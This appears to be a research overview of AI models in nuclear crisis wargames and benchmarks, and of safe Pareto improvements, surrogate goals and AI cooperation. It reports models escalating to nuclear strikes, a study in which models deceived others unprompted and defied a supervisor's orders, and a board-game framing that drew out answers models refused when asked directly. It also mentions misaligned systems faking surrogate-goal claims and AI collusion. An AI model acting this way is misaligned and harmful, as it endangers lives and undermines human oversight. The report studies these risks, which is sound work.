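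Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. The numbers give some support for this, but they don't include a comparison with what opponents did after milder moves. If opponents would have de-escalated only 10% of the time without a threat, a 27% rate after threats would mean that threats worked fairly well.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

In nine of the games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which whoever held more territory won.

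GPT-5.2 escalated much more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached tactical nuclear use in one of six games and lost all four of its games against other models. Its opponents predicted that it would hold back, so they escalated. With a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use in all eight games and won six of them. In one, it was about to lose a mining concession on the final turn and ordered a nuclear strike because the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

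The deadline may not have been the only cause. The games with deadlines also had different stories, and in two of the four stories the model was told that its country or government would be destroyed if it lost. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The dispute over mining rights is therefore more telling, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there without any threat to its country's survival.

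Payne suggests that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out. Even under a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets, and it never chose full strategic war. This is plausible, but Payne had no access to the details of that training and could not test the explanation.

### How much of this came from the rules?

The first problem with the 95% figure is that it could count threats as tactical nuclear use. Payne's scale places threats to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a game could count as having reached tactical use when a state had only made such a threat. He notes that three times in the tournament, states made strategic threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Press coverage added to the confusion, and King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling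 in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the same percentage for threats of nuclear strikes.

Models can also cross the nuclear threshold in a high share of games even if the rate per decision is fairly low. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, so about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, 96% of games would include at least one crossing. According to *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model crossed the threshold in at most 11% of its actions. This is only partly reassuring, because a real crisis would also involve many decisions.

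The critique's main objection is to a rule about accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the simulation would replace that action with a more aggressive one, never a milder one. There were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. Payne discloses this, but his totals still count both wars as GPT-5.2's, and at one point he cites them as evidence that it was willing to go that far. Only Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately, and it did so once.

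The instructions also pushed the models towards escalation. One scenario specified that allies would desert a leader who backed down. Another included the line "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The briefing for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini was therefore partly following its instructions when it played that leader and called its unpredictability a tool.

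More fundamentally, the game gave the players almost nothing to bargain over. In the dispute over 100 units, A and B could both gain from a settlement because a fight would destroy 20 units. In Project Kahn, one side could gain territory only if the other lost it, and damage from fighting mattered mainly because it weakened each side's forces for later turns. Two players who cared only about winning therefore had no deal that both would prefer to fighting. A model playing a national leader should presumably care about more than winning, so it is still striking that no model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

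However, the rules didn't force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. With only 21 games, we can't measure such differences precisely, but the models clearly did not all respond to the rules in the same way.

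### Earlier experiments and attempts to check them

Much of this research follows *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested an earlier generation of models. The models controlled invented nations and could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences. All the models tended to escalate at first, and some got into arms races. Peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones, and nuclear strikes were rare, but escalation was sudden and followed no predictable pattern.

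Later work found similar behaviour in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in which models deceived others without being told to and sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. This comparison is valuable because Payne's games had no human players.

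In the largest test so far, models gave advice instead of playing through a whole simulated crisis. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and how the prompt described the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

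In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers, and was also the most likely to recommend not escalating.

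Models often gave different answers to the same question. Across five runs with only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a stereotype or a reasonable guess about a weaker state's strategy, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

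### Changing the language of the reasoning

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single decision in the last round of an invented conflict. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons. A launch destroys the opponent and wins the game, with no possible retaliation. Touchent varied whether the model's side was losing, level or already certain to win, and wrote the prompt in four languages. Each model faced each combination 30 times.

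Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition. GPT-5.2 did so at least 93% of the time, even when it had already won. The Claude models launched less often, and their rates varied greatly with language. When its side was certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

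To find out why, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in.

| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. When it reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and civilian deaths, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. The explanation fits the results, but nobody has traced the effect to particular training texts.

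The table also shows that the launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to think and write everything in English. The prompt was otherwise the same and already in English, victory was certain in both cases, and the instruction had nothing to do with war or ethics.

This experiment probably exaggerates how willing the models would be to recommend a real strike. Touchent told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win, and launching was always the winning move. Touchent also presented the task as an academic board game, because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

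GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments. It launched almost every time in Touchent's game, chose nuclear options between 8 and 23% of the time as an adviser, and lost its Project Kahn games that had no deadline because it was too restrained. These results are compatible, since a launch was decisive and carried no penalty in Touchent's game but risked retaliation in Project Kahn. But GPT-5.2's likelihood of escalating can't be summarized in a single number.

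### Welfare Diplomacy

The crisis games reveal little about whether models can find a deal that benefits everyone, because the rules leave little room for one. The board game Diplomacy has a similar limitation. Players negotiate in private, can break any promise, and win by conquering territory. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues built a system that played Diplomacy at a human level, but playing well includes betraying allies at the right moment.

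*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the scoring of the game Diplomacy so that players also gain from peace. Each country controls supply centres, which can support military units. Every year, a country earns one welfare point for each centre it doesn't use to support a unit. Players try to collect as many points as they can, and they can do well without conquering anyone.

In a simplified example, A and B have five centres each and play for ten years. If both disarm completely, each gets 50 points. If each keeps three units for protection, each gets 20. Suppose instead that B disarms while A keeps two units for the first year, captures two of B's centres and then disarms. A gets 3 points in the first year and 7 in each of the other nine, for a total of 66. B gets 5 points in the first year and then 3 a year, for a total of 32. Compared with both disarming, A gains 16 points and B loses 18.

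In the experiments, agents that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, achieved high total welfare when they played against copies of themselves, and welfare was higher when they communicated more. But they were easy to exploit. In some tests Germany attacked the other players after they had cooperated, and in other tests France and Russia did.

GPT-4 is far out of date, so these results don't show how today's models would play. The game is still useful because it separates two abilities that a cooperative agent needs. The agent must recognise that disarmament would benefit everyone, and it must keep enough protection, or promise retaliation credibly enough, that others don't gain by attacking it. GPT-5.2 struggled with the second ability in Project Kahn when there was no deadline. It threatened constantly, rarely followed through, and lost to opponents that had noticed this.

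### Testing for rash commitments

None of these games lets a player bind itself irreversibly, although incompatible commitments are one of the main reasons capable agents might fight. DiGiovanni plans to test whether models recommend such commitments too readily. He is particularly concerned about commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that would leave all of them at least as well off.

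Suppose A's owner tells an AI assistant that B is about to build a successor to negotiate over the 100 units, and asks for help designing one for A. The assistant could write a program that demands 60 and can never back down. Or it could first ask what happens if B does the same, and whether the program could allow a less destructive way to settle a clash. If the assistant had plenty of time and still recommended the program that can't back down without raising these questions, that would be the kind of failure DiGiovanni is looking for.

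His plan covers several kinds of failure:

- A model recommends a commitment that shuts out better options, including when the user has asked for it.
- It fails to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help.
- It misunderstands the concept even after reading an explanation.
- It is too confident about questions on which experts disagree.
- It makes a high-stakes decision without looking for relevant information, although it has the time and tools to do so.

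He would start with simple conversations, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and eventually use settings such as Welfare Diplomacy and Project Kahn. He would share the results with safety teams at AI companies and test simple remedies, such as giving the model written material about safe Pareto improvements. He has linked a preliminary example, and his later practical guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), explains what he counts as an unambiguous failure.

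Focusing on unambiguous failures is sensible because a firm commitment is not always a mistake. A policy of never paying extortionists can protect an agent, and a test that penalised every firm position would reward models for giving in. DiGiovanni also wants to avoid changing how models bargain in general, since that could have harmful side effects.

There is little evidence so far. DiGiovanni says that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, but he describes this as anecdotal. He also expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and doesn't know how well the findings would apply to future systems. A model that goes along with a user's request for a rash commitment may only be following instructions, so it would help to compare its answers with and without the request.

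### Would a model do the same in a real crisis?

One could discount these experiments for three reasons. First, they are games. People who betray their friends in Diplomacy don't usually betray their colleagues at work, and a model that launches imaginary missiles to win may likewise be doing what the game seems to require. Second, the most alarming figures come from games whose rules let aggression win. Third, the developers of the models in Project Kahn now have better ones.

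Panda and Reddie (2026), who both study wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that we can learn about language models from games between them, but very little about how people would behave. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

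This is a good objection to using the games to predict human wars. But if models escalate because of their training text, we should expect a deployed model to have the same tendency, since it was trained on the same text. Panda and Reddie's proposal that strategists write more about restraint and how to accept defeat makes sense only if training text affects what models do.

There is reason for alarm even if no model is ever given control of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of these weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note, but a model could still influence which options those people see. Military planners also routinely run wargames. When Touchent had models play a game, they answered questions that some of them had refused to answer when asked directly, so a planner might get aggressive advice without trying to get around any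 safeguard.

The comparisons within each experiment are more informative than the headline rates. We can infer from Touchent's results that Claude's restraint in one version of a task doesn't guarantee restraint in another, but we can't infer from the 93% rate how often it would recommend a real strike. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would have thought it the safest of the three models. A real crisis would probably involve deadlines, frightened officials and instructions that nobody has tested.

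These games don't isolate what a model does after a threat has failed, which is the most important gap for understanding the risk of catastrophic threats. In Project Kahn, carrying out a threat could win territory, and in Touchent's game, a launch won outright. Researchers could adapt the earlier test for spite by putting a model in Alice's position after Bob's final refusal of her demand and seeing whether it would still spend $500 to destroy his $10,000.

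## Can agents agree to make failed bargaining less harmful?

If A and B each build a successor that demands 60 of the 100 units and can't back down, the successors fight and each side ends up with 20. To prevent this, A and B could try to agree on a division, but that is hard if they disagree about what is fair. They could also keep their demands and change what happens when the demands clash. For example, they could agree beforehand that their successors will fight less destructively, so that each side loses 10 units instead of 30 and ends up with 40.

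Such an arrangement can be a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), because it leaves both sides at least as well off no matter what they had planned to demand. DiGiovanni considers SPIs an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict, because agents can benefit from them without agreeing on a fair division or giving up bargaining power. It is less clear whether each agent would choose to take part.

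### What makes the improvement safe

Let p be the programs that the agents would otherwise use, one for each agent, and let f be a transformation of those programs. Then f is an SPI if, for every p in a given set P, every agent's payoff is at least as high under f(p) as under p.

In the game between the two successors, the possible results are 50–50, 60–40, 40–60 and a fight that leaves 20 for each. Making the fight less destructive changes only the last result, to 40 for each, so neither A nor B is worse off, whichever programs they had in mind. A rule that the successors always split evenly would also replace the fight with a better result, but it would not be an SPI, because A would get 10 units less whenever A would otherwise have got 60.

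Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formulated the idea differently in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They imagine people who have representatives play a game for them and trust the representatives' skill. By default, each person tells their representative to play the real game as well as possible. Instead, the people could jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the options and to value the outcomes differently. The SPI is this new game, rather than a transformation of programs.

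The set P then contains every way the representatives might play that satisfies a few mild assumptions, such as that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The people don't have to estimate how likely their representatives are to play in any particular way. The definition in terms of f is more general, because p can be any set of programs that respond to one another.

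### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent that is meant to draw threats away from what the agent's owner cares about, and that does no harm if it is frustrated. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose Alice demands 30 from Bob, whose AI agent handles such demands. If the agent refuses, Alice will do 100 units of harm to Bob and lose 5 herself. The agent concedes 70% of the time, so Bob expects to lose 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 51, and Alice expects to gain 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 5 = 19.5.

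Now Bob also gives his agent the goal of preventing Alice from burning 4.9 units of her own money. The agent takes this as seriously as the harm to Bob, so it concedes just as often.

| | Alice threatens to harm Bob | Alice threatens to burn her money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent concedes | 70% | 70% |
| Cost to Alice of carrying out the threat | 5 | 4.9 |
| Alice's expected gain | 19.5 | 19.53 |
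| Bob's expected loss | 51 | 21 |

Alice does slightly better by threatening to burn her money. If the agent refuses, she burns it and Bob is unharmed. Bob still loses 30 whenever the agent concedes, so the surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. But it makes executed threats harmless, which is what matters most if they would otherwise cause enormous suffering.

For this to work, Bob's agent has to respond to the two threats in the same way, and Alice has to believe that it will. Bob can't just announce that he cares about Alice's money, because he would still have no reason to pay her to keep it, and she would know that. DiGiovanni points out that the agent's values don't have to change more broadly.

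Because Alice gains only an extra 0.03, a small doubt could deter her from using the surrogate threat. If she thought the agent would concede to it only 69% of the time, she would expect 19.2 from it and would go back to threatening Bob. Bob could prevent this by choosing a surrogate threat that lowers her payoff by less than about 3.9 when she carries it out. But if she thought the agent would concede less than 65% of the time, she would prefer the original threat even if carrying out the surrogate didn't lower her payoff at all.

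Spite causes a similar problem. Suppose Alice values her own payoff minus s times Bob's. Harming Bob by 100 units is then worth 100s to her, so she prefers the surrogate only if it lowers her own payoff by less than 5 − 100s. If it lowers her payoff by 4.9, s has to be below 0.001, and if s is 0.05 or more, no surrogate will work. Surrogate goals can therefore deflect a threatener who uses harm only as leverage, but not one who mildly wants Bob to suffer.

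Bob could give Alice a stronger reason to switch by making his agent less willing to concede to threats against him. If it conceded only half the time, she would expect 12.5 from such a threat. But if she overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened Bob anyway, he would expect to lose 65 instead of 51. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) mentions this drawback and focuses on agents that treat both kinds of threat alike.

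They also compare surrogate goals with other responses to extortion. A commitment never to concede would make Alice worse off, whereas a surrogate goal wouldn't. Bob could also pay her in advance to leave him alone, and in this example a payment of 20 would be less than the 21 he expects to lose. But to choose the right amount, he would have to know what she expected to gain from a threat.

### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

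In the earlier example of two agents negotiating over a successor's values, A's program demands 50%, while B's demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. DiGiovanni describes how A and B could turn these into renegotiation programs, which work as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, do what the original program would have done.
2. If it is, make the same demand as the original program.
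3. If the demands clash, propose a less harmful outcome than the one that would otherwise follow.
4. If the two proposals match, carry out that outcome. Otherwise, go ahead with the original conflict.

A still demands 50% and B demands 80%. When these demands clash, both programs propose that each side try to take over without using doomsday devices. The struggle could be violent, but both sides prefer it to one in which the devices are used.

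Simulated conflict is a more ambitious version, in which the agents simulate the war instead of fighting it and honour the result. In the original dispute, where each side would lose 10 units by fighting, the winner of a simulated war would get all 100 units and nothing would be destroyed. At even odds, each side would expect 50 units instead of 40. If A would win a real war seven times in ten, it would win the simulation just as often, so it would keep its advantage. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though he expects important differences.

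The agents would have to agree on how to simulate a war, and they might not if they disagreed about who would win it. They would also need a way to hold the loser to the result. A simple lottery with agreed odds would be safer, because a detailed simulation might itself contain minds that suffer.

### Higher demands when failure is cheap

For any fixed set of programs, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can only help. But agents may choose different programs once they expect failed bargaining to do less harm, much as a person with good insurance may take more risks.

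Suppose again that A and B each think there is a 40% chance that the other will lock in a demand of 60. If a fight leaves each side with 20, the expected value of staying flexible is 46 and that of locking in is 44, so both stay flexible and get 50. If they have arranged for a fight to leave each side with 40, the expected value of locking in rises to 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, so both lock in, fight and get 40. The arrangement was meant to help them, but it leaves each of them 10 units worse off.

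B will therefore want assurance that A isn't demanding more because of the SPI. DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could provide it. Participation independence means that A demands what it would have demanded if B hadn't taken part. Foreknowledge independence means that A demands what it would have demanded if it had known, before setting its demand, that B wouldn't take part.

To see the difference, suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will take part, and still a 40% chance that B will lock in. A fight would leave A with 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 on average, so locking in is worth 51.2 and staying flexible is still worth 46. A writes a program that demands 60 whether or not B takes part, which satisfies participation independence. But A would have stayed flexible if it had known that B would not take part, so its demand violates foreknowledge independence.

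Participation independence gives B a reason to join, because A's demand won't fall if B refuses. But it doesn't protect B from a demand that A raised because it expected B to join. If B stays out and has also locked in, the two end up in a fully destructive fight that A would otherwise have avoided. DiGiovanni says the argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important.

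Vojtech Kovarik has objected that the usual framing of surrogate goals is unrealistic, and DiGiovanni links this objection to foreknowledge independence. In the example of Alice and Bob, only the surrogate goal changed, but in practice Bob might make many earlier decisions differently because he expected to have one. Oesterheld raises the same concern about someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years and meanwhile trains their systems differently. If Bob trained his agent to concede only 60% of the time because he expected refusal to be harmless, Alice's expected gain would fall from 19.5 to about 16, leaving her worse off than if surrogate goals had never existed.

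Oesterheld proposes that Bob adopt the surrogate goal before making other commitments. The agent would then choose its own bargaining policy, and it would have no reason to be reckless because it cares about surrogate threats. If Bob set the policy first, he would be setting it for threats that couldn't hurt him. The proposal is a good answer for decisions made after the surrogate goal is adopted, but Bob can still anticipate that goal when he makes earlier decisions.

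### Staying out, or insisting on a different improvement

The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists signalling aggressiveness as an obstacle. For example, B could refuse a less harmful fight to suggest that it isn't afraid of a more harmful one, hoping that A will demand less. B might also demand more from agents that take part in SPIs if it sees their willingness as weakness.

A can discourage this by offering the less harmful fight only to opponents that don't demand more from participants. B would then lose the benefit by raising its demand. But this works only if B responds to the details of A's program. DiGiovanni notes that B might consider only whether A uses SPIs, because an agent that reacts to finer details can be easier to exploit.

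Two agents that both want an SPI may want different ones. If A and B each demand 60 out of 100 and a fight would leave each with 20, A could propose a 60–40 split and B could propose 40–60. Either split is better for both than fighting, but if neither gives way, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept in place of conflict, and its list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. If they don't, the conflict goes ahead.

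They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by using a program that secures the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the game between the successors, the Pareto-efficient outcomes are 50–50, 60–40 and 40–60, so each side can secure 40 instead of the 20 it would get from a fight.

To secure this, A adds to its list outcomes in which A gets between 40 and 60 and B gets exactly 40. B could have got 40 by giving in completely, so it has no reason to hold out for these outcomes. B adds the corresponding outcomes to its list, and the two lists now overlap at 40 for each. If A had also offered an even split, B might have removed outcomes that favour A from its list to get 50.

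The result does not require A and B to predict each other correctly or to play an equilibrium. But it does rely on several other assumptions:

- The programs can read each other's code and verify how each would have responded to other programs.
- The players choose their programs independently and submit them at the same time.
- Each player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these outcomes to its list.
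- When two programs seem equally good, a player chooses the one that accepts more outcomes.
- If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the shared rule would have picked, the rule doesn't leave anyone worse off.

The theorem also assumes that payoffs can vary continuously, which the players can arrange by using lotteries.

The guarantee, which *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes as "no less than their least preferred trade outcome", is worth most when conflict would be catastrophic. In the original dispute, A and B could divide the 100 units in any proportion. Giving everything to one side is efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff is 0, and guaranteeing that payoff doesn't improve on the 40 that each expects from a fight. But if fighting meant a doomsday device or mass suffering, it could be far worse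 than surrendering all 100 units, and the guarantee would prevent most of the loss.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee anything better, even over many rounds. If A and B each expect the other to give way almost completely in the last round, each concedes as little as possible until then, and they finish barely above the guaranteed minimum.

DiGiovanni has since described a flaw in the procedure and credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing it out. The procedure offers the minimum to any opponent that uses a similar program, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional should be straightforward, but he has not yet confirmed this formally. In unpublished work, he and others found that the main argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous choices, though this also needs a more careful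 check.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs require one side to know how the other's agent makes decisions. This may be possible with software, but not when people make the decisions themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs that depend only on promises whose violation others can detect by watching what happens. Courts or the fear of losing a good reputation could enforce such promises.

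In the main example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part of the passage by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If only one country sends its navy, that country gets control. If both do, they fight a damaging war.

Before acting, the countries play what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each secretly writes "navy" or "diplomacy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. Both have already promised to carry out an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, that depends on what they wrote.

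| Choices of A and B | Usual payoffs | Average payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose diplomacy | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| A chooses navy, B diplomacy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| A chooses diplomacy, B navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last case, but the formula they use for the other payoffs gives −4. An even chance of joint diplomacy or war would achieve it.)

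The extra value comes from outcomes in which one country controls the whole passage, worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other. Neither would normally claim it, because doing so unilaterally would cause international outrage. But they can promise to use a lottery. If A writes "navy" and B writes "diplomacy", A gets the passage with probability two thirds and B with probability one third, so A's expected payoff is 5 and B's is 2.

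Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the usual payoff plus 2, so the incentives are the same. In both games, a country does better by choosing its navy only if it thinks there is less than about a 23% chance that the other will choose its own. Making the fight less harmful made locking in more attractive, and the token game avoids that problem. It works only if the countries treat two games with the same incentives alike and can find outcomes good enough to raise all the other payoffs too.

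Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider disarmament, meaning promises not to take certain actions, and promises that depend on what each player would otherwise have done. Suppose all players can credibly reveal what they would otherwise have done and can make joint promises. Then an SPI exists whenever the game still has inefficient outcomes after they rule out strategies that are always worse than another. Deciding whether disarmament can provide an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. *Safe (Pareto) improvements in binary constraint structures* (2025) studies how to infer that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how either will end.

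Checking promises afterwards is less useful if the first violation could be a devastating attack, because there may be no court or future partner left to punish it. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether surrogate goals would be easier to verify than renegotiation programs. If A gave its AI a surrogate goal and let it make all the bargaining decisions, B might only have to verify the change in goals, rather than how the AI would have behaved in every other situation.

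### Why choose this improvement and not another strategy?

An SPI may be better than what agents would otherwise do but still not be their best option. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. Bob's surrogate goal reduces his expected loss from 51 to 21. But if Alice will see his agent's policy before deciding whether to threaten him, he might prefer an agent that never concedes, because she would then have nothing to gain from a threat and he would lose nothing.

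The gap arises in Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework because they compare the SPI with one default, in which the representatives play the real game. They don't show that the SPI is better than every other set of instructions Bob could give.

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by looking for transformations that improve on any programs the players might choose. Bob could then give a surrogate goal even to an agent that never concedes. If Alice has already committed to making a threat and carrying it out, the surrogate goal can save him from 100 units of harm, because she would rather burn 4.9 units than spend 5 on hurting him.

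This is a convincing reason to combine the two policies if Bob would have refused to concede anyway. But Alice may suspect that he chose such a firm policy only because the surrogate goal made refusal safe. She might then ignore surrogate goals in agents like his, so Bob would still have to show that he would have chosen the same policy without the surrogate goal.

### A first test with language models

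Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and then corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount.

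The researchers asked each model for 20 responses to each threat and measured how often it gave in. They tried four methods:

- They explained surrogate goals in a prompt and asked the model to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples that paired surrogate threats with suitable responses.
- They had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation in a separate conversation.
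- They used the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

In the three-step method, the model that decides whether to concede isn't told that the original threat was harmless. If it were told, it might refuse for the same reason Bob would.

Fine-tuning matched the models' ordinary responses most closely, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. The fine-tuning results come only from GPT-3.5. That model refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable results for just 55 of the 101 scenarios.

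The researchers also checked whether the models started trying to prevent money from burning when nobody had made a threat. Across 1,216 such situations, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuned models and more than 10 for the simple prompt when the model couldn't reason before answering. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions. Overall, the three-step method had the fewest side effects.

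In early trials, even strong models often gave in as much to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. The researchers had to instruct them not to give in to the pointless ones. A model that concedes to every threat treats real and surrogate threats alike, but anyone could exploit it.

These experiments show that a language-model agent can behave as if it had a surrogate goal in simple situations, but nobody played Alice's part, so they didn't test whether a threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe it and change its threat. With the three-step method, Alice would have to check the software around the model as well, since Bob could remove the translation step. The experiments also allowed the models only to concede or refuse. If Bob could answer a negative advertising campaign with positive advertisements, it isn't clear what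 his agent should do when Alice threatens to burn money instead. All the models tested are now far out of date.

### Decisions that could rule SPIs out

If SPIs make everyone better off, capable AI systems may adopt them without our help. DiGiovanni thinks this is likely, but not overwhelmingly so. Early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make commitments that rule out an SPI later or give others no reason to join one. Systems might also adopt SPIs only after a serious conflict has started.

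DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible protection against misalignment, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in any later conflict. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult people, and thinks it would add minimal risk. The exception would have to be narrow, because a misaligned system might falsely claim that some other change to its values was a surrogate goal or that it couldn't reach anyone.

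The order of decisions could also matter. If surrogate goals work only when agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, an agent that makes its demands first may lose the option. And if others are harder to persuade to join once one side has committed, waiting too long could unintentionally rule out an SPI.

DiGiovanni's agenda has three parts. The first is the plan to test models for rash commitments. The second is research on when agents would want to use SPIs and which early decisions could prevent their use, which he hopes to turn into a checklist for AI systems and their overseers. Third, he hopes to persuade AI companies to take cheap precautions, such as including good explanations of SPIs in training data. He would not ask for expensive changes at this stage.

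The third part is to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research. DiGiovanni is developing a benchmark of which tasks they can do reliably, such as spotting errors in arguments about SPIs. He plans to keep it internal for now, because training models on it might also improve their reasoning in ways that could be dangerous. He is less worried about a misaligned assistant sabotaging this work than he might be in other areas, since SPIs are meant to benefit every party, including misaligned systems.

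The Center on Long-Term Risk has also published plans for its SPI work in 2027. It intends to keep asking experts for feedback on them and says it wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed.

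## How can cooperation between AI systems be promoted without aiding collusion?

Safe Pareto improvements limit the damage when bargaining fails. We can also try to make cooperation worthwhile for AI systems in the first place, either by changing the rules under which they interact or by training them differently. But agents that cooperate well with one another may harm everyone else by doing so. For example, two petrol stations that can rely on each other will find it easier to keep their prices high.

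### How rules can make cooperation pay

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, A and B get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, A scores more by defecting, whatever B does.

Repetition changes this because B can respond in later rounds. Suppose B cooperates until A defects, and then defects forever. Let d be the value A places on the next round relative to the present one, which may reflect A's impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. If A always cooperates, it gets 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). If it defects now, it gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, so d must be at least one half. Below that, A will defect, because B has no harsher punishment in the game.

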